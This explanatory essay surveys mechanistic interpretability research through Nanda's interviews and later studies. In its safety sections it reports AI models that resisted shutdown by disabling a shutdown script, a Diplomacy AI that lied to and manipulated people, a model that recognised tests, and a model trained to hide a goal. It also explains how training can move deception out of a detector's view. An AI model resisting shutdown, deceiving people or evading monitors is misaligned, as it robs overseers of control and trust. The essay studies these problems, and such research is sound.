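Attention patterns are easy to read, but Nanda warned that they can easily mislead. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to do still has to attend somewhere, often to the first token. Someone who looked at "The cat sat on the mat" might conclude that the word "the" is very important to many heads. Even a head that attends to an informative word may be reading information that earlier heads stored at that position.

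Another quick method is to find the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and look for a common theme. Nanda considered this useful but only suggestive, and cited *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which ranked sentences from several collections by how strongly they activated one neuron in the final layer of BERT, a Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages they described events on particular dates, and in novels they showed people pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases.

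This neuron was typical. Annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the neurons they examined, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. But each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and random directions in the model's activation space produced patterns just as often as neurons did (82%). So a convincing theme is poor evidence that a neuron stands for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that each collection occupies its own region of the space, where similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten in almost any direction will have something in common. They recommend testing on several collections.

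Deletion can also fail, more surprisingly, because other parts of the model compensate. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others direct attention away from it, and three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. But when the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference between the names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

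Filan asked how anyone knew that these heads were important if deleting them did so little. One answer is patching, and the other is direct logit attribution. Because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs $o_h$, the logit difference splits into one term for each component (leaving out a rescaling step, and writing $u$ for a token's unembedding vector):

$$\text{logit(Mary)} - \text{logit(John)} = \sum_h (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot o_h$$

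A large positive term means the component directly favours "Mary". The method misses heads that work only by influencing later heads, so Wang and colleagues traced those by patching individual paths.

Nanda described the deletion as setting a head to zero, but Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, because later components may depend on a typical value. They and Nanda both guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a later study by McGrath and colleagues found that backups typically restore about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% would be noticeable, but the 5% drop in GPT-2 Small shows that a researcher can't count on a loss that large.

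Backup heads also make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues' circuit alone achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is missing nothing. Removing randomly chosen heads did affect both equally. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56.

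The circuit did lead to a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should make it choose the wrong name more often. With "Mary had a good day" added between the two clauses, GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John did not raise the rate. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

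### What later work found about patching

Nanda told Filan that patching gives "extremely good evidence" that the copied activation contains the information that distinguishes the two inputs. Later work, some of it his own, has made the technique look more sensitive to how it is done. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), he and Zhang tested different ways of corrupting the input and measuring the effect, and found that these choices can change which parts of the model look important.

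With Makelov and Lange, he also showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching only some directions within an activation can create an illusion. The patch can change the answer by activating a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this definition of an illusion is so broad that it covers good explanations, and they attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Neither side disputes that patches can change an answer, but they disagree about what this reveals about the model's normal behaviour.

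Patching and deletion can also disagree when both are working correctly. Suppose one answer leads another by 1, and two components each contribute 0.5 to that lead. Deleting either component leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer doesn't change. But if a patch changes one component's contribution from 0.5 to -1, the lead falls by 1.5 and the answer flips. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves in a simplified model that patching any single component may be able to flip an answer even when deleting any single component can't. A researcher who used only one of the methods would be misled.

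The most serious difficulty is that there may be no single circuit to find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC 75 times on five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC is a program that automates the search by removing connections whose patching has little effect. In every run the model had to continue a repeated sequence, but the tokens ranged from common to rare. The circuits looked different, even in repeated runs with tokens of the same frequency. Yet connections found with common tokens also helped with rare ones, and a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. In a control task where models used two different rules, the same methods detected the difference.

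Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits overstates their accuracy. It keeps every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only the connections in the circuit, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Patching is still good evidence that a component can affect a behaviour, but several diagrams would fit the same patching results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a ten-step audit for such results, including reproducing some of the patches and repeating the analysis with other measures, prompts and random seeds.

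### Causal scrubbing

Nanda rated causal scrubbing highest among methods for confirming a circuit, calling it "the best step I've seen here by far". The induction-head percentages given earlier come from this Redwood Research test, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example. If a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation with one from a different even number should not change the answer.

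Nanda suspected, correctly, that different hypotheses could get the same causal scrubbing score, though he said he hadn't studied the method closely enough to be sure. For example, one researcher might claim that a component stores a positive number and another that it stores the number's square. The same inputs are interchangeable under both claims, so causal scrubbing makes the same replacements and can't tell them apart. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a similar pair of hypotheses, published by Scheurer and colleagues in 2023, and shows that stricter rules about how an explanation may correspond to the model's activations can separate them.

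In *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues also found that errors can cancel out. A wrong hypothesis may make the model better on some inputs and worse on others, so that its average performance looks right. A reply to the post argues that the method can distinguish between two sorting algorithms, for example, if the hypothesis spells out the intermediate steps. The reply recommends treating causal scrubbing as a way of calculating what a hypothesis predicts. On that view, a failed prediction is strong evidence against a hypothesis, but a successful one doesn't rule out rival hypotheses.

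### Weighing the evidence on induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* offers six arguments that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use text from much earlier to predict the next token. Filan wondered whether six arguments should impress him more than three. Nanda joked that the sixth was "kind of cheating", since it was just that the other five, which are stronger for small models, presumably hold for large ones too. He thought the number of arguments mattered less than whether they shared assumptions.

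Olsson and colleagues report that in every model they examined, up to 13 billion parameters, induction heads appear during a short stretch of training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. This finding depends on identifying induction heads correctly, but their test covers only repeated sequences, and a head that passes it may do something else in ordinary text. In GPT-2 Small, for example, Wang and colleagues found induction heads that signal where a name appeared earlier instead of predicting the word that followed it.

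Nanda therefore valued the "smeared key" experiment, which changes the model's architecture and doesn't require anyone to label heads. The researchers removed the need for a previous token head by mixing each position's key with the previous position's:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \alpha\, k_j + (1-\alpha)\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the weight $\alpha$. The key at "Bond" can now include information about "James" without help from another head, so even a one-layer model can do induction. If the researchers have understood the mechanism, one-layer models should become better at in-context learning, and induction should no longer be delayed until two heads develop together. Nanda reported that, as predicted, one-layer models with smeared keys did much better than ordinary ones, and that the sudden improvement during training disappeared.

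While explaining this, Nanda began to argue that the paper's results would hold however a model implemented induction, then realised that this experiment was an exception. Smeared keys help with the standard two-head circuit, but not with heads that match longer phrases or find the earlier token by its position. He concluded that the two-head circuit was important, but that the experiment did not prove that all induction heads in large models use that circuit.

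Later studies looked at few-shot tasks, in which the model continues a pattern from a few examples in the prompt, such as countries with their capitals. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified the attention heads in GPT-J that mattered most for such tasks. These heads attended to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but some showed no induction on random repeated tokens. These function-vector heads contribute to an internal representation of the task.

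Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance much more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. They also found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. This weakens the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, at least for few-shot tasks. It doesn't directly refute the original result, because Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones.

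### Advice to newcomers

Nanda considers the ability to attack one's own results among the most important skills in the field. He tries to think of dull explanations that would ruin an elegant hypothesis, and said that several projects he mentored turned out to have such an explanation. Researchers should also expect bugs. During the work on induction heads, major bugs invalidated results more than once, and the team had to rerun the experiments.

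To study a puzzling phenomenon, Nanda recommends building a "model organism", a small network that shows the same behaviour, and understanding it completely before drawing wider lessons. His work on modular addition followed this approach, and he gave Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* as another example.

He told readers of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* to skip the tensor-product notation, along with the eigenvalue scores. People he had mentored spent more time on these and a passage about "virtual weights" than on everything else in the paper, and none of it was essential. (Filan said he had liked the tensor products.)

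Nanda also encouraged people to find out whether the work suits them. He described it as part mathematics, part natural science and part programming, with experiments that run quickly. He thought some people who would dislike other kinds of alignment research would enjoy this kind, and vice versa.

By 2023 Nanda had produced several resources for beginners. "Concrete Steps to Get Started in Mechanistic Interpretability" was a guide from the basics to a first research problem, and "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" listed problems to work on, roughly ranked by difficulty. He had also written a 33,000-word explainer and TransformerLens, a software library for saving and editing a model's activations. Nanda and Smith wrote a guide to the necessary skills, starting with linear algebra, because they thought most people greatly overestimated how much they needed to know.

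His 2025 guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, advises beginners to spend no more than a month on the essentials, covering them broadly instead of mastering each one. They should then do projects of one to five days to practise skills on which they can get feedback quickly, and work up to full projects in stretches of one or two weeks. Nanda stresses that the field is an empirical science and that people can learn it on their own with modest computing power.

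He has also become keener on simple methods. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations. He also said that his success was mostly luck, because he had joined a tiny field just as it began to grow, when a newcomer could quickly become one of its most experienced people.

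## Judging whether the work helps safety

Nanda told Filan on AXRP that he works on interpretability partly because it is fun, which matters a lot to him. He also thinks it could make advanced AI safer. He expects people to build AI systems at least as intelligent as humans. Such a system may behave well because it has the aims its developers intended. But it could look the same from the outside if it had learned to deceive them, exploit flaws in its training, or pursue a slightly wrong version of what they wanted.

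Nanda's example was an AI that plays Diplomacy. Its makers had marketed it as honest and cooperative, but he said it "blatantly lies and manipulates people successfully". When it proposes a joint invasion of Germany, the message looks reasonable whether or not the offer is sincere, so someone who studies only the messages may not be able to tell whether it is lying. Understanding how the model produced the message would require noticing the plan behind it.

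Filan asked whether the point of mechanistic interpretability was to judge particular systems or to build a general science of deep learning. Nanda preferred the first. He wasn't sure that a better science of deep learning would reduce the risk, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it increased the risk.

Nanda described success as a sliding scale. If many people could spend two years looking for misalignment in one system, that would be "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful". Getting a reasonable idea within a day of whether a system is deceptive would be better. Automated checks that other alignment researchers could use to test their methods would be better still, and the most ambitious possibility was to build such measures into training. He also thought that showing AI companies a subtly deceptive system, with a tool that exposed the deception, might persuade them to be more careful.

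Nanda warned that training against a tool easily breaks it, and that no tool was robust enough for him to be comfortable with any amount of this. A simple detector shows why. Suppose it measures deception by projecting the activations $x$ onto a direction $d$, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(d \cdot x)^2$$

Training can reduce the second term by making the model less deceptive or by moving the same information to a direction that the detector doesn't read, and the formula rewards both equally.

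### Could the work do harm?

Filan worried that interpretability papers might do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. Nanda said this was "by far my strongest guess" for how his work could do harm. If researchers ever understand networks as well as he hopes, they should also be able to improve them.

He became more concerned because of a new architecture meant to track information over long stretches of text. Its designers had compared it with induction heads and might have taken the idea from them. Nanda called it S4, but S4 dates from 2021, before Anthropic's papers on induction heads. He probably meant its successor H3, from December 2022. H3's designers used a synthetic induction task to find out what earlier models of this type lacked.

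Filan compared interpretability to scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more parameters, data and computing power. Safety-minded researchers did much of the early work on scaling laws, but in Filan's view it mostly helped other people train better models. Nanda thought it plausible that scaling laws had done more harm than good, but tentatively argued that the analogy was bad. Scaling laws give a company confidence that a bigger model will be worth the money, but reveal nothing about what happens inside it. He expected interpretability to be much less useful for building AI. He admitted that the comparison was unfair, since he knew the main results of scaling laws and couldn't know those of interpretability.

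Nanda's rule of thumb was to be very cautious about publishing anything closely tied to improving the most advanced models, including work that finds and fixes their faults. He was more relaxed about small models, individual circuits, new techniques and general insights into deep learning. The rule is somewhat at odds with his doubts about whether a general science of deep learning is good for safety. Following it would also mean being cautious about publishing much of his team's work since 2025, when the team began to concentrate on the behaviour of advanced models.

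### Cherry-picking and scale

At the end of the interview, Nanda himself raised the criticism that mechanistic interpretability might be hopeless. He thought it was legitimate to accuse the field of cherry-picking, since induction heads and modular addition involve neat, algorithmic tasks. Researchers might succeed up to some level of difficulty and then fail completely, and he said all the available evidence was consistent with this.

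Nanda replied that the field kept surprising him. He had assumed that networks were an inscrutable mess until Olah and colleagues found meaningful neurons in image models. They then found circuits, and replaced some curve-detecting neurons with hand-written ones that more or less worked. Nanda expected none of this to carry over to language models, but much of it did, and induction heads turned up in models of every size. These surprises are a reason to keep trying, but they don't answer the criticism, because they came from the problems researchers chose to tackle. Nanda granted "a decent chance" that the field was "just completely doomed", and wanted other people to pursue approaches that assume it is.

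The other problem was scale. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, so a person explaining one neuron a day would need nearly 13,000 years. Nanda said this "seems like a really nice problem to have", because nobody yet knew how to explain GPT-3 even with unlimited time. He expected AI to be able to do much of the labour by the time it became dangerous. Researchers also might not need to understand the whole model if they could find the circuits for deception, awareness of being tested, and internally represented goals.

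### The turn to proxy tasks

In 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal".

Nanda's main reason was that so many small influences affect any answer. When a model outputs that Michael Jordan plays basketball, it may be recalling a fact, but it may also be associating "Jordan" with basketball, favouring a common sport, and keeping the answer in English. A complete explanation would have to cover all of these. He compared this level of detail to knowing that someone is talking 1% faster because they slept half an hour less than usual.

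This also weakens his earlier hope that finding the circuits for deception might be enough. By 2025 he thought deception might be a single concept inside the model or the result of many simple rules of thumb. Researchers often can't check this, because they don't know whether a model that said something false was lying or mistaken. However much of the model they understand, the deception could be in the part they don't. He no longer expected interpretability to show reliably that a model isn't deceptive, though he didn't expect any other method to either.

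In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. They were disappointed by the progress that they and others had made. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as acting differently in tests, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act over many steps.

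The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was an important part of this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition by rewriting an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{most } z_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ should correspond to one feature. The team spent much of 2024 on this decomposition, and judged progress by how closely the sum matched $x$ for a given number of non-zero terms. The match improved but never became exact, and nobody could say what a smaller error meant for understanding the model. The researchers learned more from trying to use the features. They had predicted that a classifier built on the features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features did help the team discover things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's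 internal signal for whether it has information about a person.

The team now advises researchers to choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models where success would be evidence of progress on a problem that matters for future models. Its leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests but had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team took a direction associated with being tested, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour, but thinks this is unlikely.

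The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the model. But the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

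Proxy tasks also guard against self-deception, which Nanda had come to see as a serious problem in the field. He told 80,000 Hours that later work had found mistakes in his paper with Chughtai on group operations, although its evidence had seemed very good. He also cited a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave directions to the tower by way of Rome, as if its knowledge had changed. But if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, such a model could also answer "Rome". The edit had apparently overridden the old fact instead of replacing it.

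Success on a proxy task can also be misleading. In one test that Nanda admires, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. A team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. But the teams also had a dataset that included some of the documents used to instil the goal, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search. Such a search might not work on a model that had developed a hidden goal by itself.

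### The dispute over the pivot

The safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments on the Google DeepMind post, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical benefits of their theories before developing them. He thought researchers who consider only work likely to be useful within ten years would miss the deepest results. He also feared that pragmatic work might turn into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, without making models any safer. He named mechanistic interpretability as one of only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him.

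Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could substantially reduce the risk. The two disagree partly about what would count as success. Ngo wants principled methods that would let people know in advance that they had solved the problem. Shah thinks methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would.

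Nanda's best-known result supports Ngo. He told 80,000 Hours that he had no idea the modular-addition network used trigonometry until he looked, and no proxy task would have led him to look for it. His team now advises against exploring toy models and GPT-2 Small without a convincing reason, because they are too far from advanced models. But curiosity also led the team to work on sparse autoencoders for a long time with little to show for it. The team now tries to decide within two weeks whether a project is likely to be productive, and concedes that it may miss some breakthroughs as a result. Its members disagree about how much basic science to do, and they say that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several.

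Lindsey takes a position in between. According to the Google DeepMind team, his team explores freely and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a check at the end. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began with someone wondering what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. The Google DeepMind team thinks this approach suits researchers with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that most people are in that position.

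A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted from full understanding towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. This is strong evidence that the change of mind extended beyond Nanda and his employer. But one of Lindsey's reasons, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, complicates the advice to start with simple methods. The method that explained Gemini's behaviour so easily may therefore become less reliable, which makes tools for reading a model's internals more urgent.

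### Are neurons readable after all?

When Filan asked what to work on next, Nanda said the biggest gap in the field's understanding of transformers was the MLP layers. He wanted to know what superposition was doing there, and suggested reverse-engineering the neurons of a one-layer model. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the problem. Cammarata had worked with Olah on the image-model circuits that first impressed Nanda.

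Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the image model that had helped convince the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He and Olah had first presented one of its circuits as superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He attributes the model's hard-to-interpret final layers to its architecture. In a model with newer design features but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions didn't mix unrelated concepts either, but their concepts were coarser, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

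He thinks most neurons in language models that seem to have several jobs developed through a chain of association. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". These neurons can have positive or negative activations, and he counts the two sides of each neuron separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of these sides have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as "one thing".

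Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approached the question differently in work for Anthropic's fellows programme. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, as well as at what makes it fire. In the current type of MLP layer, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms,

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_g \cdot x)\,(w_u \cdot x)$$

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The neuron then adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. Because $w_{\text{out}}$ is fixed, a neuron that responds to very different texts may still make the same contribution each time. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

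Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This evidence is important because it doesn't depend on finding a common theme in the texts that activate a neuron most, the method that misled people about BERT. But a neuron could still contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

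Other results support the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single dominant function, though some did have several.

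That experiment used one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a greater number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire had also left one always-active block out of its count, and including it raises the original model's share to about 18%. inneratom-ai's study measures how many neurons matter, so it doesn't test Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one job.

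Critics also doubt how much follows from that claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Both Hilton and Cammarata could be right, because a person can know what every part does without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. The new results make superposition look like a smaller obstacle than Nanda thought in 2023, but they don't solve the problem of scale.

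The pragmatic test is whether readable neurons are useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports mixed results. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge only hide it. Nanda had suspected this in 2025, when he said the field of "unlearning" should rename itself "knowledge suppression".

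### Handing the work to AI

Nanda's answer to the problem of scale depended on automation. Researchers still did most interpretability work by hand in 2023, but he said his best hope of fully understanding a model like GPT-5 was to have AI systems do much of it, including the judgement calls. He thought these systems would need to be more capable than the language models of the time, though perhaps not quite at human level.

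That had changed by December 2025, when Google DeepMind listed among the field's successes that researchers had made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to help choose neurons for their safety tests. Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each one. To check the descriptions, they had a second model use them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Simulating a neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

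The 95% figure comes from a fairly easy comparison, since random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. The simulation is a harder test, and it worked only where neurons fire strongly. Still, agents can now do a good part of the work of explaining neurons one at a time, which Nanda imagined taking a person a day for each of GPT-3's millions of neurons. They have not yet shown that they can take the next step of explaining how those neurons work together across a whole model.
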